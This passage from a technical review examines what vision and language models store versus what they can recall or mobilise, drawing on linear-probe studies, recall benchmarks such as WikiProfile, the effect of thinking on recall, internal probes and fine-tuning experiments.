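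He and colleagues conclude that probe and fine-tuning scores are largely uncorrelated. For a contrastive method, however, the two scores have a correlation of 0.99, calculated from the figures in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). Chen and colleagues trained 13 networks with 24 million to 795 million weights. Probe accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 79.8%, and accuracy after fine-tuning on all ImageNet labels ranged from 76.3% to 83.1%.

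These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues used one pre-training method and varied the architecture, mostly its size, and bigger networks did better on both tests. The three masked autoencoders in the table also improve on both tests as they grow. The two tests disagree when the methods differ, as with the huge masked autoencoder and the base-size MoCo v3, which have nearly the same probe score but differ by 3.7 points after fine-tuning. A linear probe can therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing a network's size but a poor one for choosing its pre-training objective.

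### Four sources of error in a linear probe

A probe score alone does not show why a network did badly. Dubois and colleagues split the probe's error into four parts by measuring it under increasingly difficult conditions.

- Approximation error is what remains if both the encoder and the probe are the best that their architectures allow. Dubois and colleagues estimate it by training the same architecture on labels and counting its mistakes on its own training images.
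- Representation usability error is the extra error from using the self-supervised encoder instead, still with unlimited data. They estimate it from the probe's mistakes on the images that the probe was trained on.
- Probe generalisation error is the extra error from training the probe on limited labelled data. To estimate it, they train the probe on most of the pre-training images and test it on the rest, which the encoder has seen but the probe has not.
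- Encoder generalisation error is the extra error on images that neither has seen.

For the base-size masked autoencoder, the error at these four stages is 1.00%, 21.42%, 30.88% and 34.00%. Each component is the increase from one stage to the next:

| Source of error | Masked autoencoder | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Representation usability | 20.42 | 10.12 |
| Probe generalisation | 9.46 | 10.38 |
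| Encoder generalisation | 3.12 | 2.36 |
| Total | 34.00 | 23.86 |

The masked autoencoder's total is 10.1 points higher, and usability accounts for all of the difference. The two networks depend about equally on labelled data and generalise about equally well to new images.

Dubois and colleagues measured 169 networks this way, covering 28 pre-training objectives and seven years of research. Usability error was the largest source of error in early networks, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mainly because of contrastive methods. Probe generalisation error has been the largest source since then. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with RotNet to predict how far an image had been rotated had a usability error of 36.2 points and a probe generalisation error of 21.7. For a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, published three years later, the errors were 0.2 and 21.4 points. Approximation error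 was negligible throughout, and encoder generalisation error stayed small.

In the newer networks, the categories are easy to separate with a straight boundary, and the remaining difficulty is finding that boundary from a limited number of labels. This is the job of adaptation, but pre-training affects how many labels it needs. A representation with more dimensions gives a linear classifier more ways to separate the categories, but also more weights to fit, as in the k/n₂ term of Du and colleagues' bound. Dubois and colleagues tested this by taking representations of 1,536 and 384 dimensions from a single trained network. With all the labels, the larger representation scored 77.3% and the smaller one 77.0%. With three labelled images per category, the larger scored 49.6% and the smaller 57.9%.

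The best network can depend on how many labels the user has, even when the adaptation method is always a linear probe. With all of ImageNet's labels, a wide ResNet trained with SwAV reached 76% accuracy and a large vision transformer trained with MSN reached 74%. With three labels per category, the ResNet reached 37% and the transformer 63%.

The decomposition does not fully separate acquisition from mobilisation, because usability error includes both information the encoder never learned and information it learned in a form the probe cannot use. The masked autoencoder is at least partly a case of the latter, with features that need a more flexible probe. The estimates also require the probe's training images to come from the encoder's pre-training data, so they do not measure transfer to a new kind of image. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the networks themselves and warn against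 reading their comparisons of design choices as causal.

### Useful features in the middle of the network

A probe on the last layer can also miss features that are easy to read from other layers. Abnar and colleagues found that for tasks unlike the upstream one, such as classifying images of colorectal tissue, a classifier attached to an earlier layer did better than one attached to the last. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a vision transformer with 50 layers and 1.9 billion weights to match images with their captions, then trained it for a shorter stage on videos. They froze the model and tested each layer on a range of tasks.

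The best layer depended on the task. For tracking objects through a video, it was layer 32, where the network scored 56.8, compared with 42.8 at the last layer. Up to layer 32, each patch of the image attends mainly to its neighbours. From layer 33 on, every patch also attends to a few background patches that collect information about the whole image, which seems to help with recognising what is in a picture but not with following an object's edges. Networks trained with other objectives also tracked objects better at an earlier layer than at the last. A network that Apple trained to predict captions and images scored 54.7 at layer 13 of 24 and 29.3 at the last layer.

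Bolya and colleagues also tested how changes to the pre-training recipe affected a smaller version of the network. Together the changes raised the best layer's score on an object-finding test by almost 10 points, but the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Two of the changes, a larger batch and a new optimiser, made the network fit its pre-training objective better and raised its ImageNet accuracy, but did not improve the best layer's score. Tracking only ImageNet accuracy, or only the last layer, would therefore have been misleading about which changes helped.

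They then trained the network further to bring the useful features to its output, a step they call alignment tuning. For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce what a frozen copy of the same network computed at layer 41, while hiding most of the image. They also used SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects, to teach the network which patches belong together. The table gives scores with frozen features before and after this step. Depth scores measure error, so lower is better.

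| Task | Best layer before | Last layer before | Last layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | 56.8 | 42.8 | 61.5 |
| Labelling every pixel | 41.5 | 38.6 | 48.9 |
| Estimating depth (error) | 0.249 | 0.309 | 0.275 |

On depth, the step recovered a little over half of what the last layer had lost. On the other two tasks, the last layer did better than any layer had before, so the step did more than move existing features. Some of the improvement presumably came from SAM 2.1. When Bolya and colleagues trained the last layer to match only the network's own layer 41, it did well on pixel labelling, depth and finding objects, but not on tracking. This is the clearest case of mobilisation here, because everything the last layer had to reproduce was already in the network.

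To prepare the network for use with language models, they attached a version of Meta's Llama to layer 47, discarded the last three layers and trained both to predict the next word on 70 million images, documents and videos. They then connected the encoder to a different Llama model and compared it with the original encoder, using the best layer of each. Accuracy rose from 60.8 to 72.4 on questions about documents and charts, and from 73.3 to 78.1 on questions about photographs. Since the comparison already used the original's best layer, these gains are at least partly new learning, and the training data included many documents.

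Spatial alignment mattered less when the whole network was fine-tuned. On a standard object-detection test, the original network scored 57.0 and the aligned one 57.8. On a second test with more categories, the scores were 51.9 and 54.2.

### What correlations can show about separate phases

If pre-training and adaptation were independent, the best pre-training recipe would be best under every adaptation method. Strong correlations between upstream and downstream scores are consistent with this, but they can also arise when a third factor, such as architecture, raises every score. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by training the same architectures from random weights on each downstream dataset. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy from scratch was 0.55 across all 12 datasets and 0.86 on the five larger ones. The networks trained from scratch had no pretrained knowledge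 to mobilise, so better architectures could explain a good part of the correlation between upstream and downstream scores on larger datasets.

Scale is another common cause. Abnar and colleagues varied the size of a vision transformer, the share of JFT it was trained on (from 2% to 100%) and the number of passes over the data. For a given downstream task, the results all fell on roughly the same curve, so upstream accuracy predicted the downstream score whichever of the three had changed. Other training choices moved networks off the curve. Scale may also be why Singh and colleagues could rank networks so well with a list ordered mainly by size.

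Correlations across models are therefore useful for predicting the gain from scaling up the same training recipe. They are weak evidence for independence because they can break down when the objective or the training settings change. The reversals between masked autoencoders and contrastive networks are direct evidence against independence, as are the settings that improved ImageNet accuracy but made the frozen features worse.

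A correlation also doesn't distinguish knowledge stored in pre-training from knowledge added by adaptation. Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but the margin was sometimes tiny. On a dataset of 196 kinds of car, their best network scored 93.3% after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from random weights. It could therefore learn nearly everything it needed for that task from about 8,000 labelled photographs of cars.

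## Measuring what language models store and what they can recall

A network's score after fine-tuning reflects both what it stored during pre-training and what it learned from the new examples. Prompting a trained language model avoids this problem because a prompt does not change the weights. Calderon and colleagues questioned 13 models, from Google's small open Gemma 3 to GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and graded over four million answers.

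### Ten questions for each fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the group Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two questions restore the original context. In one, the model gets the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue. In the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.
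- Two direct questions ask for the bassist without the passage. One stays close to the article's wording and the other uses everyday language.
- Two reversed questions, again in two wordings, name Paterson and ask for the band.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reversed ones with four options each.

A model answers each question eight times without thinking and eight times with thinking, which means writing intermediate text before the answer. It passes a question if most of its gradable answers are correct. As before, a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, and as known if it passes all four direct and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues measure encoding only without thinking, so that the model has less opportunity to work out an answer it has not stored.

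Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts and wrote the questions. It rejected facts that a reader could guess from the preceding passage. It also dropped a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions had more than one correct answer.

### Five profiles

Calderon and colleagues illustrate the problem with the band Oasis, which gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. A model asked which band made its debut there might get the answer wrong for quite different reasons. Their framework sorts each fact into one of five profiles for each model:

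- Encoding failure: the model cannot complete the passage about Oasis's first gig, and it cannot answer the four questions even with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model completes the passage correctly but fails at least one of the four questions, with or without thinking. It might say where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk.
- Recall with thinking: the model completes the passage and passes all four questions, but only if it thinks first.
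- Direct recall: the model completes the passage and passes all four questions without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model cannot complete the passage but passes the four questions with thinking. It might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

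| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |

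GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98% of the facts in the benchmark. They fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12% with thinking. Newer models have since replaced both, but they had little room to improve on encoding in this benchmark.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more without necessarily getting better at recall, citing the Gemma 3 family. As these models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But a model can only have a recall failure on a fact that it has encoded, so a model that encodes more has more chances to fail. As a share of the facts they encode, the larger models recall much better, with direct recall rising from 6% in the smallest Gemma to 47% in the largest.

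The saturation is also specific to facts from Wikipedia, which language model developers train on heavily and other websites copy. A model that encodes 98% of these facts may encode a much smaller share of those in company reports or local newspapers.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier studies had usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to limited storage capacity. If these figures are representative, large models now store most rare facts on Wikipedia but often cannot recall them.

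Models also do worse when a question reverses the order of the source. Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse" in 2024, after finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not complete the reverse. Next-word training is a plausible cause. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". On the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions 82.9% of the time and both reversed ones 74% of the time. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions.

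The gap between direct and reversed questions largely disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis should also fail when Oasis is one of four options. They infer that the model has stored the association in both directions but can generate the answer in only one.

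This shows that the models can recognise the answer, which is weaker than having stored it. A model might choose Oasis because it has learned that Oasis was a Manchester band and that the other three options were not. Xia and colleagues tested this kind of elimination by replacing the correct word in four-option questions about definitions with a wrong word that partly fitted the definition. Models chose the substitute in 28 to 41% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. They chose the correct word far more often when it was available, so elimination is unlikely to explain all their correct answers, but multiple-choice scores probably overstate what a model has stored.

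Calderon and colleagues checked two other explanations for the reversal gap. The questions that test encoding have the same answer as the direct questions, so analysing only encoded facts might favour the direct questions. The gap remained when they included all facts. It also remained when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

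A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one question out of two, and as knowing it if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model passes every question with the same probability, whether or not it sees the passage, and the outcomes are independent. This model has no special difficulty with recall, but its scores would be as follows.

| Chance of passing each question | Facts encoded | Facts known |
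|---|---|---|
| 96% | 99.8% | 85% |
| 89% | 98.8% | 63% |

The right-hand column almost exactly matches Gemini 3 Pro's recall of popular and rare facts, so a seven-point drop on every question, with or without the passage, would be enough to produce the 21-point recall gap between the two.

Independence is an extreme assumption, because a model that passes a question in one wording will usually pass it in another. If the model in the second row always passed both wordings of a question or failed both, and did the same on the two tests of encoding, it would encode 89% of the facts and know 79%. The built-in gap would then be 10 points instead of 36. Even then, the gap between popular and rare facts would be 7 points for encoding and 13 for recall. Comparing rare and popular facts therefore cannot show on its own that rarity hurts recall more than storage.

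The comparison between direct and reversed questions does not have this problem, because a model must pass two out of two questions in each direction. Comparing the direct question alone with the same question preceded by the passage would also be fair, since only the passage differs.

The passage may also let a model infer the answer instead of recalling it. The passages have a median length of 100 words and often include names, dates and places connected with the answer. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not just give the answers away, but a larger model could make better use of the same hints. Testing models on passages about invented people, or about events after their training ended, would show how often they can fill the blank without having stored the fact.

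Calderon and colleagues ran several checks on their measurements:

- They raised the pass mark from half of the answers to 99%. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors.
- They had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 answers, and it agreed with Gemini's grades on 98.2%.
- They resampled the answers and found that eight per question were enough to estimate each overall pass rate to within about half a point.
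- They compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests. After correction for the number of tests, none showed a significant difference.
- They inspected 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. In a sample of 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed, they found three more errors.

These checks make it unlikely that grading errors or random variation explain much of the result. Faulty questions can still look like recall failures, but at the rate found in that sample they would account for only a small share of those failures. The higher pass mark makes each question harder but keeps the rule of one out of two against four out of four, so the problem with the definitions remains. The tests of wording compare overall success rates, so they would not reveal a model that gets some facts right only in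 one wording and an equal number of other facts right only in the other.

### Thinking as an aid to recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking turned 40 to 65% of facts that were encoded but not directly known into known facts, compared with 5 to 20% of facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. But the comparison is uneven, because an encoded fact may have missed the standard for knowledge by a single question, while a fact that was not encoded had also failed both questions with the passage. The strongest models also had very few facts that were not encoded, about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

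Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2.

Thinking might help only by making answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. Models would then give at least one correct answer in eight more often, but would not become more consistent. The models trained to think did become more consistent. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get most of them right. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from training, though the model families also differ in size and data.

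Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They used models that let users turn thinking on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. On 1,000 difficult factual questions, thinking nearly doubled pass@k for the open model Qwen3-32B at larger values of k. Questions that required several steps benefited no more than simple ones.

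Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on the difficult questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, and on a second set of questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the benefit did not come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. The filler contains no information, so the additional correct answers must come from the weights. They suggest that the model uses the additional tokens for further computation before answering. On the difficult questions, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

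Real thinking text worked better than filler, and the researchers found that much of the difference came from related facts the model wrote down while thinking. A model trying to recall where Oasis first played might first write that the band came from Manchester. The researchers extracted these facts, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the gain from thinking.

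The Wikipedia passage in Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding contains the same kind of related facts, so the test probably measures recall with a strong cue. If so, it is a good way to find out whether a fact is in the weights, but "encoded" and "recalled with thinking" differ mainly in whether the cue comes from the passage or from the model's own thinking.

A drawback of the method is that the model can get the related facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with access to web search to check the facts in every sample of thinking text. Samples that contained an invented fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. In a simulation, choosing samples without invented facts improved accuracy.

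Models do not seem to use thinking for recall as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did better on factual questions when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or programming. That paper and *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both use reinforcement learning to train models to recall more. Fine-tuning a model on new facts, however, may interfere with its recall of facts it already has.

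### A first letter as a cue

Xia and colleagues' example of "unilateralism", which Qwen2.5-72B produced only after being given the first letter, was the clearest case in a larger experiment. They gave six open models the definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for the words. A model failed on a word if none of its 21 attempts was right. The models failed on 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese words, which the researchers had chosen to be harder.

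They then retried the failed words 20 more times under each of three conditions. The table gives the share of words that the models produced at least once, with results for all six combined.

| Prompt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The definition again, with no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The definition and the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| The definition and a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

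The models saw the same words and definitions each time and only the hint changed, so the correct hint caused the gain. In the row without a hint, the models produced about one English word in nine on further attempts, so 21 failures do not prove that a model cannot recall a word.

A first letter might help the model retrieve the word, or it might narrow a search for any word that fits both the letter and the definition. Xia and colleagues tried to tell these apart with other kinds of hint:

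- They gave the first letter of an invented word. In 1,600 English cases, the models never produced it.
- They gave the first letter of a real word that did not match the definition. In English, the models produced that word in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 53 to 73% for the correct word.
- They compared the correct word with wrong ones that fitted the definition equally well. The correct English word still came out more often, by 29 points.

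A search would also pass over invented words, because the prompt asked for a real one, and it would favour words that fit the definition. Only the comparison of equally good fits is hard to explain by search. That comparison is based on 44 English words, and there was no difference in Chinese.

All these models have surely stored the word "unilateralism", but they may not have stored its link with the definition. If the letter only narrows a search, the model could be working out the connection on the spot. In that case, the experiment would show that a small hint can greatly affect performance, but not that the hint helps the model recall a stored association.

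The effect also seems specific to words. Xia and colleagues gave the same kind of hint for 300 non-vocabulary facts, and it recovered 2.0% of them, compared with 63% of English words. First letters are therefore a poor cue for facts such as where Oasis first played, for which related facts seem more useful.

### Looking for answers inside the network

The experiments so far rely on a model's answers, but researchers can also look for a fact in the numbers the network computes before it answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

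One definition of knowledge is the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A scoring method gives each candidate answer a number, and a model's knowledge of a fact under that method is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, where the correct answer scores higher. Some scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of responding "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones using the network's internal state after it has processed the question and the answer.

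One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. Ranking by the probability of generating the answer got three pairs right, the "True" method got five, and the probe got all eight.

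Across three models and four kinds of question, the probe always ranked answers better than the best score based on output probabilities. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always included among the candidates. Choosing a correct answer whenever one had been sampled would have given an accuracy of 44.3%, so the probe often failed to pick out a correct answer that the model had produced.

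The probe only has to recognise the correct answer, as with multiple-choice questions. It is also trained separately, so it may have learned something that the network does not use or even contain. Hewitt and Liang raised this objection in 2019 and proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn by itself.

As precautions, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, trained it on questions that contain none of the tested facts, and used it only to rank answers to the same question. The probe cannot have memorised that Volvo makes the B58, but it could have learned general signs of a good answer, such as sharing a word with the question. In the Volvo example, both correct answers contain "Volvo" and none of the wrong ones do, so that rule alone would produce a perfect ranking.

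The results in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) make the objection more concrete. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the correct option from a model's internal state, then compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the probe was for two models.

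| Test | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| Stereotypes about age (BBQ) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| University science and mathematics (MMLU) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| School science (ARC) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The probes had almost no advantage on most tests of knowledge, where hidden facts should matter most. Their largest gains were on tests of misconceptions and stereotypes. In the stereotype test, the correct answer to about half of the questions is that the text does not contain enough information. Llama chose that option 13 to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38 to 51% of the time. The probes may have learned that this option is often right, because they were trained on correct answers. Park and colleagues instead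 suggest that a tendency to give definite answers overrides the models' knowledge. Either explanation would fit the results, and neither involves a missing or hidden fact.

### How much of the hidden knowledge is hidden

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a model whose internal states seemed to hold far more information than its answers showed. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe trained on the model's internal states, and tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data, scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in about 96% of pairs.

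But the information could also be recovered without a probe. The model chooses between "yes" and "no" by comparing the scores it gives to the two words. The "yes" score minus the "no" score ranked valid above invalid conclusions in about 89% of pairs. However, this difference was always positive, so the model always said "yes".

Suppose the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" is 5 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one. The model answers "yes" to both, but a threshold of 4 would separate them. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such threshold on some logical structures and tested it on the others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, apparently because the examples shifted the scores towards the threshold while largely preserving their order.

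The model had already computed most of the answer, and a single number was enough to mobilise it. The probe outperformed the output scores by 0.076 in the smallest model but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These experiments used artificial logic problems, not facts.

A badly placed threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, including the Volvo example, because their method ranks the answers to one question against each other, and adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Another of Villuri and colleagues' findings is more relevant to these results. When the models wrote out their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

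*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that sees only properties of the question, such as its subject, length and keywords. For example, models nearly always give wrong answers to questions that mention a year after their training ended, so a probe could learn to spot the year without learning anything about the model's memory. Servedio (2025) objects that many earlier studies used artificial statements, so it is uncertain whether their probes would work on text that a model writes itself. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found information about correctness in the models' internal states, but their probes only carried over between tasks that needed similar skills.

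Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether such probes detect anything specific to the model. They trained one probe on a model's own internal states to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and another on a different model's states to make the same prediction. The two probes did about equally well in most cases. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects difficult questions would work for either model. Xia and colleagues found the same pattern with words. The average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's failure on a word better than any probe on the model itself.

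Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, so that difficulty shared by both models could not improve the predictions. On factual questions, a model's own states gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On mathematics they gave no advantage. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if each model has its own store of facts and its internal states partly reflect whether it has retrieved the fact it needs.

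## Fine-tuning experiments: what is kept, changed and added

Prompting does not change a network's weights, but fine-tuning does, so it can add knowledge as well as mobilise it. To separate the two effects, researchers have compared the same network before and after fine-tuning, limited how much of it fine-tuning can change, and fine-tuned models on facts outside their existing knowledge.

### Where a model handles facts before and after post-training

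In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to two descendants, one with SFT only and one that had gone through all of Meta's post-training. They did the same for a Mistral model. Their method, causal tracing, copies pieces of a network's internal state from one run to another to find out which pieces matter. They applied it to pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model sees four labelled examples and then labels the statement TRUE or FALSE.

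1. Run the true statement and save the internal state at every word and every layer.
2. Run the false statement in the same way.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the state at one word and one layer with the saved state from the true statement. Repeat this for every combination of word and layer.

If a replacement pushes the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, that position carries information the model uses to judge the statement. Du and colleagues averaged the effect over all the pairs in a dataset, which gave a map with one value for each word and layer. They then rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1 and set those below 0.5 to 0. The table shows how closely the maps of the Llama models agree.

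| Statements | Pairs | Correlation, base and SFT | Correlation, base and fully post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 238 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| The same, negated | 215 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| One number is larger than another | 406 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| One number is smaller than another | 487 | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| Spanish words and their translations | 25 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| The same, negated | 33 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
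| Facts taken from the SFT data | 55 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

In every model the important positions were the subject, the object and the last word. The correlations probably overstate how similar the maps are, because setting low values to 0 makes the maps agree wherever both are low. Individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. Each map is also an average over many statements, so it shows where the network handles facts in general. A model that had lost a tenth of its facts in post-training could produce almost the same map. The result is good evidence that post-training preserves the mechanism for handling facts, but weaker evidence that it preserves any particular fact.

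Du and colleagues also copied states between models. Copying the base model's state into a post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, and it has also developed new ones that the base model cannot use.

Refusals showed a similar asymmetry. The direction in the internal state associated with refusing harmful requests differed between the base and post-trained models. The post-trained model's version worked in the base model, but the base model's version had little effect in the post-trained one. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same before and after post-training, and worked in both models. Post-training seems to change how a model treats a request more than how it represents whether something is true.

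### What a classifier keeps, discards and learns

The picture is less conservative for classifiers. Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, define a network's knowledge as the combinations of inputs that affect its output. Take the sentence "he has a green thumb", and let v be the log odds that the network gives to the correct label. The interaction between a set S of words is

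I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

where v(T) is the output when the network sees only the words in T. Suppose v is 2.0 with "green" and "thumb" visible, 0.3 with "green" alone, 0.4 with "thumb" alone and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4, the part of the output that depends on the two words appearing together.

Jiang and colleagues measure what a pretrained network contributes to a new task by training a linear probe on the network and computing the interactions behind the probe's answers. They compare these with the interactions in the fine-tuned network. If an interaction falls from 1.4 to 0.5, they count 0.5 as preserved and 0.9 as discarded. If it rises from 1.4 to 2.0, they count 1.4 as preserved and 0.6 as new. If it changes sign, they count none of it as preserved.

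Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on pictures of birds, cars and everyday objects, and two versions of BERT on film reviews. By their measure, less than a third of the original interactions between inputs survived. The networks mostly discarded complex interactions, which involve many inputs, and learned many new complex ones. The researchers also trained the same architectures from random weights on the same data. These networks learned only 13 to 45% of the interactions that fine-tuning had preserved, which may explain why pre-training helps even though fine-tuning discards most of the original interactions.

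A "discarded" interaction here is one that no longer affects the output on one task, though the network may still retain it. The interactions measured in the pretrained network also depend on the probe, and the preceding sections showed how much a linear probe can miss. Still, the sizeable share of new interactions is hard to explain if fine-tuning only releases knowledge the network already has.

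### Lost answers and lost facts

A language model often gets worse at general questions after fine-tuning on a specialised subject. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a model has lost the facts or only the ability to produce them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on medical multiple-choice questions, using target responses that gave the correct option and an explanation. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests in other subjects hardly changed.

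The two kinds of test cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues wrote multiple-choice versions of a set of TriviaQA questions. On the same facts, open-ended accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first word of the correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking of possible first words.

They next read 300 answers that the base model had got right and the fine-tuned model had got wrong. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the answer. For example, the model sometimes began with the correct word but then added an explanation, which counted as wrong because the scoring rule requires an exact match. The rest included genuine errors, such as a plausible but incorrect name. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

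The prompt changes no weights, so the fine-tuned model must still have held what it needed for those answers. Much of the apparent loss of recall was a change in style, which the model presumably learned from the long explanations in its training data. The other 10% could be forgotten facts or facts that need a better prompt. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2025) reports similar results. Across 18 datasets and two models, SFT made scores highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The paper also reports that models may forget subject knowledge that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

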